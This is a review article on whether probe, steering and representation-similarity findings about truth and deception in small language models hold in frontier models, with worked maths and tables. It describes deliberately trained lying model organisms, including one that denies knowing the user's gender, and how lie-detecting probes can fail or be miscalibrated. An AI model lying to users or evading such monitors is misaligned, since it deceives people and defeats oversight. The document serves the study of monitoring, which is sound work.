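# Do activation-level alignment findings from small language models hold in frontier models?

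## What was found in small models, and what it would mean for it to hold in large ones

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces the next word. Researchers can record and change those numbers while the model runs. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, use this access to look for signs that a model is lying or has recognised a test, and to steer its behaviour. Many of the best-known results come from models with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Safety concerns are mostly about frontier models, the most capable of their day, and very few people have access to the internals of those models.

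Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked up the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) used in each of 184 papers on model internals. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, although much better open models already existed. The count is two years old, but the reasons for it remain. Companies that sell access to their best models return text but not the models' internal numbers. Very large open models are hard to run, since one with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. Some methods also require training, an expense that the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) counts as a barrier for academic groups.

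Outside access to frontier models has widened a little. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. But that text doesn't include the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. To learn whether a lie detector built on a small model's activations would work on a frontier model's, outside researchers usually have to rely on the company that owns the frontier model or extrapolate from smaller ones.

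### Reading a truth direction

True and false statements make a good test case because anyone can check the labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and tested whether the models' activations separate the true ones from the false ones.

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, and that vector is an *activation*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each vector has 2,304 entries. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step from one layer to the next as

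$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

The *residual stream* is a running vector $h$. Each layer reads it, computes a change and adds that change back, so something an early layer computes can still be there many layers later.

Marks and Tegmark first tested which of these vectors affect the model's answer. They ran the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on a prompt whose last statement was true, with Toronto in place of Chicago, and saved every activation. Then they copied the saved vectors one at a time into a run on the false version. Some of the copies that moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE were at the end of the statement and its full stop, so they collected activations there, at layer 15.

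A *linear probe* is a small classifier on such vectors. It computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and counts the statement as true if $s$ is above zero. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ shifts the cut-off. There are several ways to pick $w$. Logistic regression fits it to labelled examples. *Difference of means* skips the fitting and sets $w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

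The choice matters when the statements also vary along another feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts $w$ away from that feature, because doing so separates the two classes more cleanly. The resulting $w$ classifies well but is no longer the direction along which truth varies.

### Changing it

Steering puts the direction to work. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h$ with

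$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the *steering vector* and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark used their probe directions as $v$, scaled so that, on the probe's own measure, adding $v$ turns the average false statement into the average true one. They then asked the model to label statements about Spanish vocabulary TRUE or FALSE. Write $D$ for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of steering on false statements is

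$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

which is 0 if nothing changes, and 1 if the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and difference of means scored 0.77. Yet the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a direction that is good for classifying statements can still be poor for changing the model's output.

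Both methods need someone to choose the contrast in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e} h + c), \qquad h \approx W_{d} f + d$$

Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too many non-zero entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a *feature*. A person or another model has to examine what activates a feature to learn what it represents. If a feature activates on false statements, for example, its column in $W_{d}$ can serve as a steering vector.

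### Scoring a detector

Papers report probe performance using several metrics that give different results. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It uses no threshold, so it measures only ranking. A detector in use needs a threshold, and is then judged by its true positive rate (the share of lies it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of honest answers it flags). *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged.

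In a test set of 100 lies and 1,000 honest answers, a probe that flags 60 of the lies and 10 of the honest answers has a true positive rate of 60%, a false positive rate of 1%, and a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. A probe that never flags anything classifies 91% of the answers correctly but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Researchers interested in monitoring tend to fix the false positive rate at around 1%, because honest answers vastly outnumber lies. Even at that rate, a probe raises 10,000 false alarms for every million honest answers.

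*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how far AUROC and balanced accuracy can diverge. On models the researchers had trained to lie, one probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat replies, was in the wrong place for these models. The same result would therefore look like a partial success or a failure depending on which measure was reported.

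A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a problem behaviour so that they can study it. One of Cooney and colleagues' organisms assumes that the user is a woman, picks feminine verb forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, and denies any knowledge of the user's gender when asked. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and fine-tuning may have taught a model organism to make the statement without giving it that belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a probe fails on one of these models, the test case may therefore be at fault rather than the probe.

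### Five things "it holds" can mean

If researchers find a truth direction in a 7-billion-parameter model, the claim that this finding holds in a model a hundred times larger could mean any of five things.

The least demanding meaning is that the concept is still *readable*, so that some probe trained afresh on the larger model separates true from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed this kind of separation in a toy transformer with a single layer. In their training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, then learned over longer training to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict later tokens. If one layer and suitable data are enough, a readable truth direction in a frontier model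 would not be surprising.

A stronger claim is that the *same recipe* works, with the same kind of training data, the same token position and the same way of choosing $w$. Marks and Tegmark found a problem with this in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The two smaller models collect information about a whole statement at its closing full stop, but the largest did so only for the statements about cities, not for the Spanish ones. Truth was still readable, but a recipe that always reads the full stop relies on a pattern that holds only some of the time in the largest model.

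Then there is *effect size*. With directions learned from the city statements, the effect of steering false statements towards TRUE went from 0.13 in the 13-billion model to 0.55 in the 70-billion one when logistic regression supplied the direction. With difference of means it went the other way, from 0.77 to 0.58. So "does steering get stronger with size?" has two opposite answers in a single experiment, depending on the recipe. (Two models are not a trend in any case.)

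People usually compare layers across models by *relative depth*, the fraction of the way up the model, because the same layer number can be at different depths. Layer 15 is a bit over a third of the way up the 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B but less than a fifth of the way up the 80-layer 70B version. Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris" in two small models from different makers. Steering worked at layer 22 of 26 in one and layer 13 of 16 in the other, both a little over four-fifths of the way up. It did nothing in either model at the halfway layer, where practitioners usually steer.

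In the most demanding sense, a finding holds in a large model only if the *same direction or mechanism* produces the effect there. Vectors in models of different sizes usually have different numbers of dimensions, and their axes have no common meaning, so "same" can't mean the same numbers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists ways a component could be the same across models: it could perform the same function, sit at the same absolute or relative position, emerge at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight or activation space. Trott treats the same function as the minimum requirement.

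Even near-identical models can match on one of these and differ on another. Trott studied attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that attend to the immediately preceding token, in models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with each size trained from nine random starting points. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in all the models, after about 2 billion tokens. Their location in the model varied a good deal, even between models of the same size. Trott examined what the heads attend to but did not test what they contribute to the output.

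True and false statements can be separable in models of every size even when the mechanism behind the separation differs, as Marks and Tegmark's number statements show. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false versions of "x is larger than y" separate cleanly, and so do those of "x is smaller than y", but along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separate along a shared direction. A researcher who used only "larger than" statements would find a clean split in both models and report that the truth direction holds. But the main direction in the 13-billion-parameter model can't be tracking truth, because it flips when the wording changes from "larger" to "smaller". A direction that tracked only whether the first number is bigger would produce exactly this pattern, and a lie detector built on it would mark the true statement "fifty-one is smaller than ninety-two" as false.

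This evidence comes from plots of the directions along which the activations vary most, so it doesn't rule out a fainter truth direction in the smaller model. The smaller model probably has one, because probes trained on both kinds of number statement together scored over 95% on the Spanish statements in both the 13-billion and 70-billion models. The direction that stands out most changed with size, so a carelessly designed method will pick up a different direction in each model.

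Even within a single model, a probe can also succeed at layers where steering fails. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified Billa's prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering by adding a direction at the early layers had no effect on the output.

Which sense matters depends on how the finding will be used. A company that wants to monitor its own frontier model can train a new probe on it, so it needs the recipe to work, and whether a small model uses the same mechanism matters little. An outside researcher with no access to the closed model needs much more to hold, because they can't retrain the probe or adjust its threshold. Anyone who hopes to suppress lying by subtracting a direction needs that direction to help cause the lying.

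### Small, large and frontier

*Small* models here have fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and *large open* models are open-weight models with about 70 billion to a trillion. *Frontier* models are the strongest of their time, and most are closed. Models between about 10 and 70 billion parameters, like LLaMA-2-13B, are best described by their size. Others use different cutoffs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, counts open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters as small and only those above 150 billion as large.

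Parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do. Cooney and colleagues point out that, when they wrote in 2026, Artificial Analysis' capability index ranked Llama 3.3 70B below the reasoning version of Qwen 3.5 2B, which has about a thirtieth of the parameters. (Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 2B (Reasoning)* lists the small model at 7, while Cooney and colleagues' table lists Llama 3.3 70B at 14.) This matters for research on lie detection, where Llama 3.3 70B has been the usual "large" model.

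There are other cases like this. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) put Qwen3.5 27B level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting and with a 122-billion-parameter model from its own family. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that by August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind open models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Parameter count is also ambiguous, since many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For example, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model activates about 3 billion.

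Larger models still have advantages, though, including more factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall and hallucination, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored −30 and GPT-5 scored −10. This matters for truth probes because if a model never learned which country a city is in, a probe can't read from its activations whether a statement about the city's location is true.

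Models that differ in size usually differ in many other ways. According to Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B*, Meta released that model in December 2024, and it answers directly, without a chain of thought. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 2B* describes an Alibaba model from March 2026 that can reason at length and takes images and video as well as text. The two companies also used different training data and post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. If a probe worked on one of these models and failed on the other, the cause could be size or any of these other differences.

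The clean experiment is a *size sweep*, which runs the same test on models that differ only in size. Few model families allow this. As Trott observes, the available models reflect particular research or commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. Pythia, a research suite trained on the same data at every size, is an exception, but its largest model has only 12 billion parameters. Commercial families include larger models but control less for other differences. Even within LLaMA-2, Meta gave the 70-billion-parameter model a different attention design from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter ones. Cooney and colleagues instead tested 31 open models from many families and plotted detector performance against the capability index rather than parameter count. Capability is closer to what people worry about in frontier models, but this comparison combines the effect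 of size with everything else that makes one model more capable than another.

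## Reasons to expect the findings to carry over, and reasons to doubt it

### Concepts as directions

Probes and steering vectors rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents a concept such as truth or gender as a direction in its activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out what the hypothesis implies for a model's last activation, which determines the next word.

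At that point the model has one vector $\lambda$ for the text so far and one vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ it could write next. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. If we compare two words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If queen minus king, woman minus man and all similar differences point along one direction $g$, then $\lambda \cdot g$ shows which word of any such pair the model makes more likely, so $g$ works as a linear probe for gender. To steer the model, one can add to $\lambda$ a vector that has a positive product with $g$ and a zero product with the directions for unrelated concepts, such as French versus Spanish. This makes "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the language.

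Probing and steering both follow from the premise that word pairs that differ by the same concept are separated by roughly the same direction in the model's representation space. Park and colleagues tested this premise on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The pairs shared a direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

Lie detectors usually read the middle layers of a model, but this theory covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. There is also no neat list of word pairs for deception. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., covers concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is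 an animal", and tests more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3, but its theory is also limited to the last layer.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) helps extend the argument to models of different sizes. It compares models that assign identical probabilities to every next token. Under suitable conditions, it proves, certain linear properties hold in all such models or in none, even if the models have different widths (numbers of entries per activation). The probabilities depend only on the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$. If two models agree on all of those products, the parts of their vectors that affect the output must be linear transformations of each other, and a linear transformation turns directions into directions. Language models all train on roughly the same human text, so one might hope that small and large models assign similar enough probabilities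 for the result to carry over.

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily similar, even though no linear map relates their internal vectors. They made one model by shuffling the other's word vectors, then made all the word vectors very long. Both models put nearly all their probability on the same word, so their disagreement about the remaining words barely affects the usual measure of difference between their outputs. This can also happen in practice, since some image classifiers they trained performed about equally well with quite different representations.

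In their synthetic tests, though, wider networks did learn more similar representations, which fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on shared representations as they improve. And a frontier model doesn't make nearly the same predictions as a 1-billion-parameter model anyway, because it is built to make better ones.

### Interference in wide and narrow models

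A separate argument for carrying over is about noise. Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which they can do if the features' directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. The price is *interference*: a probe for one feature also picks up some of every other feature that is active at the time. Write $v_j$ for the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ for how strongly it is active. A probe $w$ for feature 1 then gives

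$$w \cdot h = (w \cdot v_1) f_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} (w \cdot v_j) f_j$$

where the first term is signal and the sum is interference.

To estimate that sum roughly, suppose the directions are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and the probe is $v_1$. Two such vectors have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as often negative as positive. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel and the noise comes to about $\sqrt{100/d}$, against a signal of 1. The width $d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and 4,096 and 8,192 in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. The table also shows what share of true cases the probe catches if its threshold allows 1% false positives, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

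| Width | Typical overlap | Noise, 100 active | Caught | Noise, 1,000 active | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 67% | 1.14 | 7% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.16 | over 99.9% | 0.49 | 38% |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.11 | over 99.9% | 0.35 | 70% |

On these assumptions, a probe that is mediocre in a very small model should work well in a large one. But the benefit depends on width, which grows much more slowly than parameter count. The largest LLaMA-2 has ten times the parameters of the smallest but only twice the width, so the noise falls by a factor of 1.4. That reduction matters a lot with 1,000 active features, but little with 100, because interference was already negligible in the smaller model. If a more capable model also has more features active at once, it can lose the whole advantage, because about 1,070 active features at width 8,192 produce as much noise as 100 at width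 768.

Real feature directions aren't random, but training can only choose which features overlap. It can't reduce their average overlap much below that of random vectors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of directions. For 100,000 features in 768 dimensions, the bound implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.036, the same as for random vectors to two significant digits.

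Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found the same pattern in a toy network trained to compress and recover sparse data. When the network represented all its features at once, squared overlaps and error both shrank in proportion to 1/width. They report that four families of open language models match the toy model quantitatively. Shi and colleagues accept the fit but still consider the mechanism unproven in real language models.

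The calculation leaves out correlations between features. Text in which someone lies also tends to involve secrets, motives and conflict, so the other active features aren't an independent sample. Even at width 8,192, 100 overlaps of 0.011 would add up to 1.1 if they all had the same sign, which is more than the signal. To guarantee a good linear readout for every possible combination of active features, the width has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

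The calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because logistic regression can tilt a probe away from overlapping features. In an example from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a cat probe at right angles to the happy direction still detects "cat" perfectly.

A model can also represent a feature that a linear probe reads poorly. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single dimension holds two features, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A readout that takes the positive part of $h$ for $f_1$ and the negative part for $f_2$ is wrong only when both features are active, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature. A linear probe could therefore fail in a narrow model that represents a feature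 and succeed in a wider model that has room to separate it from others.

### What happens to a push on its way up

Finding a readable direction is not enough for steering, because a change along it must still have an effect after passing through all the later layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, measured how predictable this effect is in three sizes of GPT-2. They took difference-of-means directions for ten tasks, such as detecting toxicity or positive reviews. At each layer, they nudged the last token's activation along these directions and recorded how much a score for the concept changed at the final layer. They then tried to predict the change from each layer's nudge with a linear model that tracks only 32 dimensions.

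The rank correlation between predicted and measured curves averaged 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 in the medium one and 0.995 in the large one. The response to a small push therefore became more predictable with size, which gives some reason to hope that bigger models can be steered by calculation instead of trial and error.

GPT-2-large is small by frontier standards, with fewer than a billion parameters, and nearly all of the improvement came in the second of two steps. The linear model is also local. Nettasinghe and Joseph fitted it around particular prompts, with the other tokens held fixed, and it describes the effects of small pushes. A response that is easy to predict can also be weak.

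Deleting a component to measure its importance can give too low an estimate because of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model make up for a change to an earlier part. Suppose a component adds 1 unit to the score for some answer. When a researcher deletes it, later components that normally contribute little add 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the researcher concludes that the component hardly matters. A frontier model has more layers after any given point and probably more components that can do the same job, so a deletion that badly impairs a small model might barely affect a frontier model.

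The self-repair argument is stronger for deletion than for adding a vector. To undo an added vector, later layers would have to counteract a change that may never have occurred in training, and a backup copy of the original computation doesn't do that by itself. Self-repair also doesn't affect a probe, which reads the activation before any repair happens. Nettasinghe and Joseph guess that redundancy helps explain their result, because it would steady the model's response to small changes. If they and the self-repair argument are both right, steering in large models would be weaker but easier to predict.

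### Concepts that change with the model

Large models can do things that small ones can't, and presumably represent concepts that small ones lack. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) give some idea of when a model comes to represent a concept linearly. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each, they fitted a linear map from the activation for the subject ("France") to the activation that produces the answer ("Paris"), and tested whether they could use the map to edit the model's answer.

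The edits worked reliably once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together often enough in training. The threshold was an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. If it falls with size, larger models have linear representations of rarer relations, but Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to tell. In the toy model in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), only some features have vectors of appreciable length below a critical width, while all of them do above it, which is compatible with a threshold that falls with size.

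This is mostly a reason to distrust negative results from small models. Failing to find a representation of "this is a test" in a 1-billion-parameter model is poor evidence that a frontier model lacks one. If a small model already represents truth linearly, though, nothing here suggests that a larger one stops doing so.

A larger model could also use different concepts from a small one. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Researchers first used linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece, which reached only 62–75% accuracy. Later probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. If a frontier model treats bluffing in a game, white lies and fraud as unrelated, a single "deception" direction from a small model has no counterpart in it.

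Two models that start out with similar predictions can also diverge during post-training, when their developers train them to refuse, to reason at length or to act as agents. Once their predictions differ, Marconato and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. This difference has little to do with size, and a small model that went through the same post-training would be a better stand-in for a frontier model.

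Some features can't be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues, cited in Lee and colleagues' survey, found that GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is the rightmost point, a probe that measures only how far right a day lies gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. No single steering vector moves every day to the next one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The circle needs two dimensions, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this is still compatible with a linear representation, provided that "linear" can mean a plane as well as a line.

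These curved representations are a weak reason to expect small and large models to differ. The circles appeared in small models, and the survey also lists a spiral for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. Methods that assume one direction per concept may fail at any size.

### What would count as the same finding

Trott's framework turns these disputes into separate claims with separate tests. Trott's examples are about attention heads. For a truth direction, the five axes might look like this:

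| Axis | Claim about two models | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both have a direction that separates true from false and changes answers when added | Probing and steering tests in both |
| Position | It is clearest at the same relative depth | Probes at every layer of both |
| Development | It appears after a similar amount of training | Probes on copies saved during training |
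| Relations | The same kinds of component write it and read it | Tracing what produces it and what responds to it |
| Configuration | It occupies the corresponding region of activation space | A map between the two spaces, fitted on unrelated text, that carries one direction onto the other |

The last test can mislead because, as Yao and colleagues point out, probes and steering vectors change differently when the coordinates change. Suppose the larger model's activations are the smaller one's with the first coordinate doubled. A steering vector $(1, 1)$ then becomes $(2, 1)$, but a probe $(1, 1)$ must become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same scores. A researcher who converts a probe as if it were a steering vector will get the wrong scores and may attribute the error to the larger model.

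Trott also suggests which mechanisms are likely to carry over. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict whatever followed it, appear at similar relative depths and similar points in training across models of many sizes. They operate directly on tokens and help with the task the model is trained on. Concepts like deception are less likely to carry over, because people defined them before looking inside any model. Truth is somewhere in between, since Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network learned to separate true from false because doing so helped it predict later tokens.

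In Trott's experiment on very small models, size had a modest effect on the development of attention heads that attend to the previous token. Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' development correlated at 0.99 between training runs of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes, and pairs of larger models were more alike than pairs of smaller ones.

Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other, even if automated tools could soon find the mechanisms in each new model from scratch. He is responding to the objection that such tools would make generalising unnecessary.

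### What the arguments predict

If interference between features limits probes, then probes retrained at each model size should improve with width, most visibly when few false positives are allowed, and adding layers without width shouldn't help. If only about a hundred features are active at once, widening a model beyond a few thousand dimensions should help little. A large gap in probe accuracy between models with 7 and 70 billion parameters would then need another explanation, such as the larger model's better factual knowledge. If larger models represent deception as several concepts, a probe should still catch the kind of lie it was trained on but get worse at catching other kinds.

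Self-repair should make a push of a given size, relative to the typical length of an activation, change the output less in deeper models. If the GPT-2 result carries over, a small linear model should still predict which layers respond best. An experiment that reports only the strongest steering effect for each model size can test the first prediction but not the second.

Neither the linear representation hypothesis nor superposition implies that a concept should appear at any particular layer, and the heads Trott studied formed in different places even in models of the same size. In the studies Lee and colleagues surveyed, the best layer was often near the middle, for instance the 15th of 28 for a set of properties that included truthfulness and sycophancy. If this pattern is general, probe accuracy should peak at about the same relative depth in every model of a family. Otherwise, researchers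 have to search each new model layer by layer, and a probe placed where it worked in a small model may miss a concept that the large one represents a few layers away.

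## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Trott's configuration test requires a map between two models' activation spaces. Researchers often start with a cruder method, running the same inputs through both models and computing a single score for how similar the two sets of activations are.

Researchers run both models on the same $n$ inputs. At a given layer, the first model's activations form a table $X$ with one row per input and one column per dimension, and the second model's form a table $Y$. The tables can have different numbers of columns, but each row corresponds to the same input in both. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first, so that the score depends only on differences between inputs. A useful score must not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. The common measures all meet this requirement, but they differ in which other changes to the activations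 leave the score unchanged.

### Five measures

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds one direction in each model such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower model has no dimensions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. It stays the same if either model's activations are transformed by an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or shear the space but can't merge two directions into one. This makes CCA suitable for questions about probes, because a retrained probe can undo any such map by changing $w$.

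This invariance is a drawback in wide models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, CCA gives a trained model's activations the same score as random numbers. *SVCCA* reduces the problem by running CCA only on the directions in which the activations vary most, for instance just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance.

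*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared overlaps between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$, and the denominator makes identical tables score 1. There is an equivalent way to compute it. For each model, make an $n \times n$ table of how similar each pair of inputs is. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables. Both tables are the same size whatever the models' widths. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction doesn't.

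*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, also compares pairs of inputs. For each model, it lists the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs, then computes the correlation between the two models' lists. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances affects the result.

*Procrustes distance* measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. Researchers usually scale both sets to the same overall size first and pad the narrower one with zeros. (To move a steering vector between models, researchers often fit a looser map that can also stretch and shift.)

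*Mutual nearest neighbours* discards distances altogether. For each input, it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each model and computes the share that appear in both lists:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^{X}_k(i) \cap N^{Y}_k(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both models. Distortions that preserve these neighbours, including nonlinear ones, don't change the score. The two models can have any widths.

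### A missing concept that barely lowers the score

Suppose model $X$ has two features, with these values on four inputs:

$$a = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad b = (1, -1, 1, -1)$$

Model $Y$ has only $a$. Let $a$ be the topic of a text and $b$ whether the text is a test of the model. The overlap $Y^{\top} X$ is $(4, 0)$, $X^{\top} X$ has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, and $Y^{\top} Y$ is 4, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{32} \times 4} \approx 0.71$$

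Now shrink $b$ to a tenth of its size. The second diagonal entry of $X^{\top} X$ falls from 4 to 0.04, and CKA rises to 0.99995. But $X$ still contains $b$, and a probe that reads only the second coordinate still separates tests from non-tests perfectly. No probe can do that with $Y$, where the first two inputs have identical activations. The other measures give these scores:

| Measure | Unchanged by | Score with full-size $b$ | Score with $b$ at a tenth |
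|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes, as overlap after the best rotation | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| RSA, rank correlation of cosine distances | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 1$ | Anything that preserves neighbours | 0.5 (ties broken at random) | 1 |

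CCA gives a perfect score in both cases because it computes only as many correlations as the narrower model has directions. If a large model had every concept of a small one plus a thousand more, CCA would still be 1. RSA is the most sensitive here, since even a small $b$ changes the order of some distances. SVCCA with a 99% threshold would remove the shrunken $b$ before the comparison.

At a tenth of its size, $b$ accounts for about 1% of the variance in $X$. That is a large share compared with the average dimension of a 4,096-dimensional language model, which accounts for 0.024%. Whether a text is a test, or whether the model is lying, could easily account for less than 1% of the variance across ordinary text, most of which comes from topic, style and language. Two models could therefore have a CKA of almost 1 even if only one of them represents the concept a safety researcher cares about.

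A low score can also be misleading. If both models have both features, but $b$ is at full size in $X$ and a tenth of that size in $Y$, a probe can read $b$ from either model. CKA is still 0.71, the same to two digits as when $Y$ had no $b$.

### Outliers, width and depth

Because CKA weights directions by their variance, a single unusual input can dominate it. If one model has only feature $a$ and another has only feature $b$, they are unrelated on the four inputs above, and CKA is 0. Adding a fifth input on which both models have the value 10 raises CKA to 0.91. If both models instead have feature $a$, and the fifth input has the value 0 in one and 10 in the other, CKA drops from 1 to 0.05, although the models still agree exactly on the other four. Davari and colleagues pointed out this sensitivity to outliers in 2023. Language models do produce extreme activation values, so Huh, Cheung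 and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cut off everything above the 95th percentile before comparing models.

Width raises CKA even when two models have nothing in common. If both tables contain independent random noise of equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 at width 768, 0.80 at width 4,096 and 0.89 at width 8,192. Reducing it to 0.05 at width 8,192 would take about 156,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance scores should be lower, but the bias still raises scores for wider models. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained image networks approached 1 as the networks got wider, and some of that rise may come from this bias.

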